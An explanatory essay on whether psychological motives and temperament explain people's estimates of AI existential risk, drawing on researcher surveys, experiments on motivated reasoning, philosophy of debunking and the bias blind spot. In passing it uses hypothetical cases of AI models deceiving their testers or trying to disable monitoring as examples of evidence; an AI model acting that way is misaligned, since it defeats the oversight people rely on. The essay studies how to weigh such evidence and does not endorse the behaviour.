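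Even a sound correlation might not apply to the people whose motives are in dispute. People usually accuse researchers, executives and activists of gloom or wishful thinking, but most of the personality data come from paid online participants, the general public and medical students. A correlation among Polish adults doesn't show what motivates the staff of an AI company. Temperament might matter more for people who have never thought about AI catastrophe than for those who have read about it for years, because newcomers have little except mood to go on. It might also matter less for newcomers, because they have no stake in the answer.

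### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

Surveys of AI researchers at least reach the right people, but the results of two of the largest seem to conflict completely. One is the 2023 survey in which half of the researchers asked put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. The research group AI Impacts conducted it that October, and the results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group wrote to about 18,500 working addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

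The other comes from University College London (UCL), whose researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025) reports that only 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) came up most often. Karanam considers this a corrective to media hype about extinction.

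The same researcher could honestly give both answers. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well be more worried about the fake videos that are already spreading. A researcher with a p(doom) of 20% who wrote "deepfakes" on the UCL form would not be among the 3.4%. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities when asked about concern instead of probability. Of these respondents, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios.

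The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Many people who fear extinction think a loss of control would cause it, so the combined share could be as high as about 8%, or lower if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but it only includes researchers who put such risks first, and the survey doesn't show how many others take them seriously.

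Small changes in wording also matter when every version of a question asks for a probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different questions about the worst outcomes.

| What the respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
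| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But researchers asked about losing control gave a higher median probability than those asked about AI advances in general, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

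The public's answers are even easier to influence. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower. If a few examples can change answers that much, a correlation between temperament and people's estimates might reflect how they use a probability scale more than what they expect.

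### The people who did not answer

The AI Impacts survey's 15% response rate is a separate problem, because some researchers refused over its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey overstates researchers' fear.

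Others have more ordinary reasons for not replying. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people are more likely to reply. A 2019 survey partly supports her. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the people who responded had published less influential work than those who didn't, and were more likely to be at universities.

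The organisers tried to prevent such distortions by describing the subject only vaguely in the invitation, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to open the survey based on their views on extinction. Of the responses, 95% were complete, which suggests that few people quit partway in protest. But anyone who remembered the headlines about the group's earlier surveys could have guessed the subject.

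It is hard to find out what non-respondents think. In a survey from the early 2010s, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), one invited expert refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". The organisers feared that non-respondents might expect human-level AI to arrive unusually late, so they chose 28 of them and pressed them by personal email. Only three responded. They did not expect a late arrival, but three people are too few to show much. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared the backgrounds of 406 respondents with those of 399 non-respondents. That could rule out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, but not one from people's opinions.

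In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how strong selection bias would have to be to change the result. About 40% of respondents gave extinction or something equally bad a probability of at least 10%. If people with that view were three times as likely to respond as others, their true share would be about 18%. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausible, since the largest differences in response rate between groups, such as academics and industry staff, were only about 1.5-fold. A difference of that size would put the true share at about 31% or 50%, depending on its direction.

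By the same arithmetic, non-response can't explain the contrast with UCL. To turn a true share of 3.4% into 40%, worried researchers would have had to be about 19 times as likely to respond as the others. Most of the contrast must come from differences in the questions. Karanam gives no response rate for the UCL survey, so similar doubts apply to its 3.4%.

Non-response can also distort the relation between two answers, which matters more for studies of temperament. Suppose fear of AI and conscientiousness are unrelated in the population, and people complete a long survey either because AI frightens them or because they are conscientious enough to finish it. The less conscientious people who complete it will mostly be afraid of AI, so the conscientious ones will seem less afraid by comparison.

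### Experiments that would separate them

The most practical improvement would be to use personality scores recorded before people formed their beliefs about AI. Some long-running household surveys already have them, such as the German Socio-Economic Panel, which first measured the Big Five in 2005, when hardly anyone had a view on advanced AI. If researchers now asked the same people for their p(doom), the earlier scores couldn't be a result of fear of AI, and the two-decade gap would weaken the effect of passing moods. But if the old scores predicted pessimism, the reason could still be a motive, darker starting assumptions or what people had chosen to read.

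To isolate the effect of motives, researchers have to change them. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree on this, but that nobody has yet done it cleanly. Little and Nunnari came close with an experiment based on the idea that unbiased reasoners should reach the same conclusion regardless of the order in which they learn things. They randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to argue for or against real ballot proposals. Some learned their side before reading about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards.

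People who had to argue for a proposal ended up more likely to say they would vote for it than people who had to argue against it. The gap was about 7 percentage points among those who learned their side after reading and nearly 12 points among those who knew it from the start. Both groups finished with the same information, so the extra 4.7 points suggest that knowing their side in advance affected how people read. In a companion experiment, politicians' endorsements had an effect of around 12 points, but the effect was no larger when people saw the endorsement first, which looks more like ordinary trust in one's own party than motivated reasoning.

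Little and Nunnari suspect that people who argue about politics for a living are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. The AI debate has many such people on both sides, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk spent eight weeks arguing. A similar experiment could randomly assign people to argue that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, and tell half of them their side before they read a file of evidence. Another could give participants $50 in either a fund of AI companies or an unrelated fund, before or after they read the evidence. A randomly chosen gift carries no information about the danger, so it shouldn't affect anyone's estimate. However, a small gift might have no effect even if shares accumulated over a career would.

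Researchers can also change the direction of the evidence while keeping its quality the same. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), psychologists with opposing theories designed such a test together and gave it to 6,181 Americans. They wrote matching claims, for example that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Both versions cited the same university, chosen from sources that the left and right trusted about equally.

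Most people shifted their views towards the evidence. On a 100-point scale, liberals shifted by an average of 20 points in the first study and 15 in the second, while conservatives shifted by 18 and 13. People with more extreme politics shifted very slightly less than others. Bowes and colleagues treat a bigger shift as a sign of greater responsiveness to evidence, but a sentence or a short blog post about one university's finding may not justify a 20-point shift, so some people who didn't shift may have reasoned better.

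In an AI version, researchers could tell participants that a new kind of safety training made models deceive their testers either less often or more often, with the same laboratory and methods either way. On its own, this design would have the flaw that Tappin and colleagues criticise, because a pessimist has honest reasons to find the good result surprising. Before showing any result, the researchers would therefore have to ask participants for their p(doom) and for how likely they thought each result would be if AI were safe and if it were dangerous. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate the new p(doom) that follows from each participant's own answers. If someone moved further than this after good news and less far after bad news, their starting beliefs couldn't explain the bias.

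In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues made this calculation easier by telling people how reliable the evidence was. Participants judged 16 political statements and then saw the word "true" or "false" after each one, knowing that it was correct two times out of three. Someone who had thought a statement 50% likely to be true should move to 67% after seeing "true". People who did better on a reasoning test updated their beliefs more accurately, and there was little sign that they favoured their own party more than lower scorers did. Evidence about AI doesn't come with a known reliability, though, and motives may have more influence when people have to judge reliability for themselves.

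A design by the economist Michael Thaler, which Little and Nunnari also describe, avoids the problem of starting beliefs in another way. Each participant first gives an estimate that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message, which may be false, that the true figure is higher or lower. By their own account both messages are equally plausible, so they have no honest reason to trust one more than the other. Thaler's participants still tended to trust the message they wanted to be true. A version about AI would need questions with checkable answers, such as how many models failed a particular safety test last year. It could also show whether pessimists prefer bad news, as their critics claim, or trust reassuring messages as readily as optimists do.

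All these experiments measure how people respond to new evidence, so they would miss a motive that shaped only a person's starting belief. Little and Nunnari point out that someone with such a motive responds to later evidence exactly as an unbiased person with the same starting belief would, which makes the motive nearly impossible to detect. They find this less troubling in the long run, because enough shared evidence eventually leads people to agree. On whether AI will cause human extinction, however, enough evidence may not arrive in time.

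## Does a psychological cause make a belief less credible?

Even if such experiments proved that anxiety had raised one forecaster's p(doom), or that owning company shares had lowered another's, they wouldn't show that either estimate was wrong. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but later chemists confirmed by other means that benzene is a ring.

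C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, invented the word "Bulverism" for a common form of this mistake, in an essay that the website Lewisiana dates to 1941. In Lewis's story, a boy called Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and Ezekiel concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again. In an extract on the website Futility Closet (2023), Lewis says that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain how they came to be wrong. He gives the example of someone who does their accounts and concludes that they have a large bank balance. You can't tell whether this is wishful thinking by studying their state of mind. You have to check the sum, and it only makes sense to ask what led them astray if the sum is wrong.

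### Bulverism on both sides

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an essay posted online, attributes extreme fear of AI to the psychology of the people who feel it. It compares the fear to paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and the grandiosity of bipolar mania, but gives no evidence that people who fear AI have these conditions more often than others. The essay also argues against the fear itself, for example by claiming that earlier fears about technology were often overblown and that people wrongly imagine machines to be malicious. But it doesn't discuss the possibility that an AI without malice could still be dangerous if it sought resources and its own survival to achieve some other goal, as the idea of instrumental convergence implies it might.

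Critics of AI safety get similar treatment. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, attributes much of a recent wave of attacks on people who warn about AI to industry insiders and political groups with "less-than-pure motivations". According to Johnston, the attackers had made the same kind of accusation, calling the warnings a paid influence campaign. It is reasonable to ask who is promoting a campaign, and Johnston accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. But a reader who concluded from the attackers' motives alone that AI needs more regulation would make Bulver's mistake, since a paid lobbyist can be right that a particular law would do no good.

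In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of Bulverism, without using the word. Alexander said Pinker had told the public, or promoted others who told the public, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that he had never called Alexander names. He still thought most extinction scenarios "preposterous", but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

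Alexander's (2026) reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, follows Lewis's order at first. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two, and in 2023 doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander calls Pinker "stubborn" only after presenting this evidence. The word adds nothing to the case, because the predictions failed whatever Pinker's reasons for making them. The predictions were also about AI's capabilities, so their failure doesn't directly show that AI is dangerous.

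Some remarks could be either an argument against a belief or a diagnosis of the person who holds it. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such odds "moods with decimal points". If Pinker means that no calculation supports the number, readers can ask Alexander to produce one. If he means that Alexander is merely gloomy, the remark is Bulverism. Either criticism could equally be made of a sceptic's estimate of 0.1%.

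### When a cause should lower confidence

Lewis's rule works for a bank balance because anyone with the accounts can redo the sum. Hardly anyone can check a prediction about human extinction that way, so people have to decide how far to trust their own judgement and that of others. Knowing what caused a belief can help them decide.

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's distinction between ordinary causes of belief and the special kind called a reason. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of remembering that a friend's new baby is named Owen, which both causes and justifies your belief that the baby is a boy.

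A personal experience can both cause a belief about AI and give some evidence for it. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that being a parent may be why the danger from a superior planner never seemed implausible. Young children try to deceive one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. Parents see every day how easily a much better planner can outwit a worse one, so their experience is some evidence about AI, even though a sceptic might put the reviewer's view down to protective instinct. The evidence is weak because an AI would differ from a parent in many other ways.

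Other causes of belief have no connection with the truth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, has a similar worry about his own relative calm, and asks whether he is simply "too much of an academic conformist" to accept the usual story of doom.

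The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such discoveries should change nothing. If Cohen had good arguments for his view, he still has them, and he can count himself lucky that his education led him to the truth. Vavova replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should obviously start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on Maine's geography.

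Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to explain when a belief's cause should worry us. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and leave convinced that they do. The researchers then email to say that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way, and that all of those participants did so. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reply that pet therapy obviously works and that you were lucky to see the data clearly, because whether you saw it clearly is what is in doubt. One of the researchers could reasonably say the same thing, since they have no reason to think they were primed.

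Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. A pessimist can't defend their anxious temperament by saying that anxious people see the danger from AI more clearly, because that assumes the danger is real. An engineer with shares in an AI company likewise can't argue that shareholders are good judges of AI because they correctly see that it is safe.

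If Vavova is right, a debunking argument needs evidence that a belief's cause makes error likely, not just that the cause has no connection with the belief's truth.

### Would this undermine every belief?

The standard objection to debunking is that it would discredit everyone's beliefs, including the debunker's own, because all people's beliefs depend partly on where they grew up, whom they met and what they happened to read. White thinks the worry rests on a demand for independent grounds to believe that we have reached the truth. Nobody can meet that demand for all their beliefs at once, because checking one's judgement always involves using it. White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to rely on their own reasoning, and suspects that someone like Cohen is really troubled by disagreement among equally able people.

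Vavova answers that the demand is too strong. People should revise a belief when they have a positive reason to expect error, not whenever they lack proof that they are reliable. White had considered only the stronger demand, as had Adam Elga in an unpublished paper on the same problem. Hearing that a scientist tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to make you a brain in a vat gives you a reason to expect error, while the bare possibility that you are one does not. The reason doesn't have to come from disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, anyone who found out would have reason to doubt it even though nobody disagreed.

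Under Vavova's weaker principle, a person whose beliefs all rested on a single conviction wouldn't have to revise it, because they would have nothing independent to judge it by. Vavova accepts this awkward consequence. Nobody's beliefs are quite like that, but the principle still requires the least revision from people whose outlook depends most on one idea, such as the coming of superintelligence or the certainty of progress.

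Others defend their beliefs by saying that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion. The sceptics and the concerned group who argued about AI risk for eight weeks may have disagreed in this way. If so, learning that a different education would have given you a different p(doom) doesn't show that your present one is irrational. Vavova points out that people can still break their own standards. Someone who normally distrusts long theoretical arguments but accepts one that promises a wonderful future has reasoned badly by those standards.

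The studies of neuroticism do give anxious people an independent reason to revise their estimates, but only slightly. By the rough estimates above, someone one standard deviation more neurotic than average would have a p(doom) one to three percentage points higher, if temperament causes the difference at all. Removing this effect from such a person's estimate of 20% would leave 17% to 19%.

The studies show that anxious and calm people differ, but not which group is closer to the truth. Vavova argues that Cohen should have become less confident because he had no reason to think Oxford taught better philosophy than Harvard, and the same reasoning applies to a Harvard graduate. A very calm person with a low p(doom) has a similar reason to raise it, unless calm people are better judges of danger.

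Evidence of bias can also be too vague to justify any particular change in a belief. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) uses the term "gray cases" for situations where a person has reason to worry about a belief but not to give it up. Yarandi argues that the person then has a practical reason to investigate further. For example, an optimist who suspects that conformism shaped their view could reread the arguments for doom before changing their estimate.

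### A warning and an argument

Someone who can't assess an expert's arguments may have to take the expert's word, and then the expert's bias matters a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, and an expert warns that it is. The reader believes that this expert gives such warnings 90% of the time when a risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low. In 1,000 such cases, the 100 high risks would lead to 90 warnings, and the 900 low risks would also lead to 90. Half of the warnings would be correct, so the reader's estimate should rise to 50%.

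If an anxious temperament makes the expert sound the alarm about 60% of low risks, the expert would raise 540 false alarms for every 90 correct warnings. The estimate should then rise only to about 14% (90/630). Discovering the expert's temperament makes the warning less informative, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe, and the estimate never falls below the original 10%.

An anxious expert would probably also miss fewer real dangers, while a cheerful expert, or one with shares to protect, would miss more. The table gives invented figures for both kinds of expert, again for a reader who starts at 10%.

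| Expert | Warns when the risk is high | Warns when the risk is low | Reader's estimate after a warning | Reader's estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Prone to alarm | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Prone to reassurance | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |

On these figures, a biased expert's opinion is most informative when it goes against their bias. A reader should therefore give a lot of weight to a habitual worrier who is calm or a habitual optimist who is worried.

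An argument that readers can check is equally strong whoever makes it. Suppose the anxious expert publishes code showing that a widely used safety test fails to detect when a model lies, and suppose this failure is nine times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. Anyone who put the probability of high risk at 10% should raise it to 50% after running the code and getting the same result, just as they should if the even-handed expert had written the code.

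Temperament can still affect which results an expert publishes. Suppose the expert ran ten independent tests, each with a 90% chance of an alarming result if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low, and published a single alarming one. Even if the risk is low, there is a 65% chance that at least one test would be alarming (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A reader who knew only that the expert had found something alarming among ten tests should raise their estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 15%, which is hardly more than the anxious expert's warning would justify without any test results. If the expert published all ten results, readers could ignore the expert's temperament. Likewise, a company's reassuring tests are weaker evidence if it publishes only those.

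Most arguments for optimism or doom combine steps that readers can check with steps that depend on the expert's judgement. For example, people can repeat an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, but the expert has to judge whether a much more capable model would do the same on a catastrophic scale. The expert's bias therefore gives readers more reason to discount that judgement than the experimental result.

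The number of people who hold a belief is also a kind of testimony. The blogger segyges, in *against doom and pause ai*, writes that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because it is "a compelling meme" than because of any particular argument. If this is true, the number of believers is poor evidence that doom is likely, but the arguments for it are no weaker. The same would apply to optimists who had merely picked up a slogan about progress.

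### The same story about the other side

People can attribute either side's view of AI risk to motives or temperament. Critics can say that safety researchers exaggerate the danger to win grants, or that developers play it down to protect their profits. They can say that anxious people look for threats, or that cheerful people refuse to see them. The same stories would sound just as plausible about nuclear war or climate change. If people could tell an equally good story whichever side was right, hearing one is not evidence for either side.

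The two biased experts in the table have equal and opposite biases. If they judge independently, and the alarm-prone expert gives a warning while the reassurance-prone one says there is nothing to fear, their statements cancel out exactly. The reader's estimate should then stay at 10%. Knowing that both experts are biased doesn't help the reader choose between them.

Knowing that one expert was less biased than the other would help. If research showed that the expert prone to reassurance wrongly gave reassurance about only 20% of high risks, rather than 60%, the reader's estimate should fall to about 3.6%. If it showed that the expert prone to alarm raised false alarms about only 20% of low risks, the estimate should rise to 25%.

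Vavova makes a similar point about Cohen. Perhaps graduate students adopt their professors' views because the professors are charismatic. This is no more of a problem for Oxford's philosophers than for Harvard's, unless the professors at one were more charismatic. But if Harvard's W. V. Quine had been very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer boring, Cohen could reasonably have kept his belief.

Testing a claim about people's motives is more useful than answering it with the reverse claim. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) tests the charge of "doom trolling", which holds that worry about AI comes from a wish to raise share prices. If that were true, experts outside the companies should be less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction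 or similarly permanent disempowerment. He also argues that the company leaders who now give these warnings were already giving them before they ran AI companies, and that many began before they joined the industry.

The leaders' early warnings are good evidence that a wish to raise share prices didn't create their belief, though money might still help sustain it. The warnings don't rule out temperament or friends as a cause, since the leaders had both before they had companies. The survey shows that many academics are worried, but without a comparable figure for company staff, it can't show that the two groups are equally worried.

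The same test can clear an optimist of suspicion. Pinker expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, years before the current boom, so the recent industry campaign that Johnston describes can't have caused his scepticism.

Even a large measured difference between two groups would show only that at least one of them was biased. To find out which, researchers have to compare forecasts with events, using questions that will be settled sooner than whether AI causes extinction. Such comparisons can contradict a plausible story about motives. For example, the experts' 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out to be too low. Anyone who had lowered them further because the experts' careers depended on AI would have made them less accurate.

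## How can forecasters detect motivated reasoning in themselves?

Forecasters who suspect other people's motives should also check their own. Introspection is an unreliable way to do this, because people who look for bias in themselves usually find less of it than they see in everyone else. Psychologists call this tendency the bias blind spot.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. Stanford students may have good reason to think they reason better than most people, so the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap for these biases shrank to 0.8 points, and there was no gap for failings that are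 hard to overlook in oneself, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking.

In a follow-up study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, but 60 of the 79 still said their ratings were accurate or too modest. If the 91 were typical of Stanford, only about half could have been better than the median student, so at least some of the 60 were wrong.

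Later studies have also found the effect. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after registering their plans. They found a gap of about one standard deviation. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found a gap of a little under half a standard deviation among 1,057 Americans and Canadians.

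Intelligence doesn't seem to help. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who reported higher scores on a college entrance exam had slightly larger blind spots about their own biases. Mandel and colleagues tested participants' ability directly and found the same pattern (a correlation of 0.20). Participants who scored higher showed less of three of the six biases the researchers tested, so some of their confidence may have been justified. But for five of the six, people who thought they were unusually free of a bias were no less prone to it.

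Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the blind spot, besides a wish to think well of oneself. People search their own thoughts for evidence of bias, although bias mostly works outside awareness. They also feel that they see the world as it is, so they assume that anyone who disagrees must be biased. Mandel and colleagues found less support for the first reason, because their participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questions create much of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person, because participants first read that people tend to have a certain bias, which tells them the answer for the average person but not for themselves.

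Feeling unbiased is weak evidence of being unbiased. A record of how a forecaster has treated the evidence is more useful.

### Noticing a motive

People sometimes notice what draws them to a belief. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley describes being strongly influenced by "the type of guy I’d be" if he held a given belief about AI. He is upbeat, likes markets and thinks technology has made life far better, so he is attracted to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering human survival. When he walks past a café or bookshop in Washington, AI risk seems shallow and abstract by comparison.

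Masley recognises that none of this is evidence about AI. He thinks the same impulses would have made him play down the risk of the world wars before they began, and of nuclear war during the Cold War. He had resisted them once, as a teacher in early 2020. About a week and a half before his school closed because of COVID, he began telling his students to take their things home every day, while most of his colleagues were still laughing off the idea. But the virus was spreading so fast that anyone who followed the numbers could see what was coming. Forecasters can follow AI's progress in a similar way, but they can't estimate the risk of extinction by extrapolating from smaller extinctions, because there haven't been any caused by AI.

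Masley also found his motive by introspection, which may have misled him. A motive he missed might affect his estimate much more than the one he noticed.

Pessimists can have personal motives too. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* describes the motives of someone with a background in mathematics and computer science who already had money, enjoyable work and respect. Working on AI risk also offered "cosmic significance", since one person's labour might decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness. The post attributes the belief partly to misleading language as well. A "self-driving" car sounds as if it has intentions, while a "pre-driven" car sounds like a machine that follows its manufacturer's rules. Avoiding language that implies intentions made more sense for the image classifiers and video recommendations discussed in the post than it does for today's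 AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

After noticing these influences, the writer became much more sceptical and suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be less than 10⁻⁵⁰. That is a different quantity from p(doom), but nobody has evidence that could justify such a tiny number for either, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger. People who discover that a wish has biased them can easily overcorrect.

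### Six tests

A simple test is for forecasters to ask whether they would judge a study's methods the same way if its result were reversed. Suppose a company reports that its new model never tried to disable monitoring in 1,000 trials. An optimist who accepts this result can ask whether they would have called the trials artificial if the model had tried 100 times. A pessimist who dismisses the trials as artificial can ask whether they would still have done so after 100 attempts.

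A study by Pronin and colleagues shows the kind of inconsistency this test can reveal. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence and received made-up scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. In those pairs, the high scorers rated its validity at 4.5 out of 7 on average and the low scorers at 2.1. The students also thought that getting a high or low score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own.

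The reversal test is imperfect because a surprising result can be a legitimate reason to look harder at the method. It is also hard to imagine not knowing a result, so the test works better if a colleague hides the result until the forecaster has judged the method.

Forecasters can check whether their reasons for distrusting people who disagree with them would rule out everyone who disagrees. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* describes two past reasons for discounting people who worried about AI: it was convenient for AI experts to conclude that their own field mattered most, and people from other fields didn't seem to know enough. Together, these objections ruled out everyone who was worried. A pessimist makes the same mistake by dismissing calm engineers as self-interested and calm outsiders as ignorant.

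Forecasters can also log how long they spend looking for flaws in evidence they like and in evidence they don't. In Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's 2006 study of political arguments, described in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, the people with the strongest beliefs and most knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments against their side. They used most of the extra time to find fault with those arguments, although the researchers had told them to be objective. For AI, a forecaster could log the next ten papers they read on whether models deceive their testers. They should also log how they chose each paper. A 2009 meta-analysis cited in the same article found that the odds of people choosing to read something were nearly twice as high if it supported their view.

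A forecaster may spend longer checking one paper than another without being biased, because unexpected claims deserve more checking and some papers are harder. How they used the time is more informative. If they rejected one paper for testing a single model but accepted another with the same limitation, the papers' difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

A third test is to write down in advance what would change the estimate, and by how much. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did then, with the caveat that this can't be defined precisely. By late 2026 a mathematician might say that everything had changed, while someone in Masley's bookshop might have noticed very little. A better commitment would name an event, a date and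 a number, such as "If an independent evaluator reports by the end of 2027 that a leading model tried to disable its monitoring in ordinary use, I will go from 20% to 26%." Even then, forecasters can protect their estimates by choosing events that would hardly matter, and the most important news may be something nobody thought to list.

Forecasters can also estimate the parts of a prediction separately and compare the result with their overall figure. They might ask how likely AI is to surpass humans at nearly everything this century, how likely it would then be to have dangerous goals, and how likely people would then be to fail to stop it. Multiplying the three gives a probability of catastrophe. However, people can adjust the parts until they produce the total they started with. Estimates of catastrophe also tend to be lower when forecasters list what must go wrong than when they list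 what must go right. Forecasters should therefore try both lists, preferably several days apart and without looking at their earlier answers.

Forecasters can also try stating the other side's case, which is harder to fake if people on that side are the judges. A pessimist could write a page on why p(doom) is below 1%, mix it with pages by real sceptics, and see whether other sceptics can identify the imitation. Arguing for the other side may also change minds. A reader who commented on *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* recalled swapping sides for a week with a religious opponent after months of debate. Two weeks after the swap ended, the opponent said he had become an agnostic atheist. But this is one anecdote, told by the person whose side he joined. In the eight-week collaboration on AI risk, both groups could state each other's best arguments but barely changed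 their views. A forecaster who passes this test knows the opposing arguments but may still judge them unfairly.

The last test is for forecasters to list what they would lose by changing their minds. In *Reasons I’ve been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI*, the writer admits wanting children and finding it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young. The writer also likes being proved right, which is nearly impossible for someone who predicts extinction, because nobody would be left to give them credit, while a wrong prediction would make them look foolish. Other people's lists might include a salary, shares or friends who hold the same view. Nearly everyone has something to lose, though, so a long list doesn't show that any of it affected the estimate. The list is most useful for deciding where to apply the other tests.

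### Biases that don't depend on wishes

Forecasters who compare welcome and unwelcome evidence can miss an error that affects both. They can also miss habits of judgment that cause mistakes regardless of what people want to be true. Five of these habits seem especially relevant to people who build or assess AI.

| Bias | How it could affect a judgment about AI | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control: expecting more success than the odds justify | Developers assume they could shut down a dangerous system | Repeated: a 1996 meta-analysis covers 53 experiments |
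| Mere-exposure effect: liking something more as it becomes familiar | Engineers trust a model because they use it every day | Repeated: a 1989 meta-analysis covers 208 experiments |
| Scope insensitivity: reacting much the same to very different magnitudes | People treat a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk alike | Repeated: many studies of how people value public goods |
| Escalation of commitment: persisting with a failing plan | A team keeps improving a design it should abandon | Repeated: reviews from 1981 and 1992, and a study of software projects in several countries |
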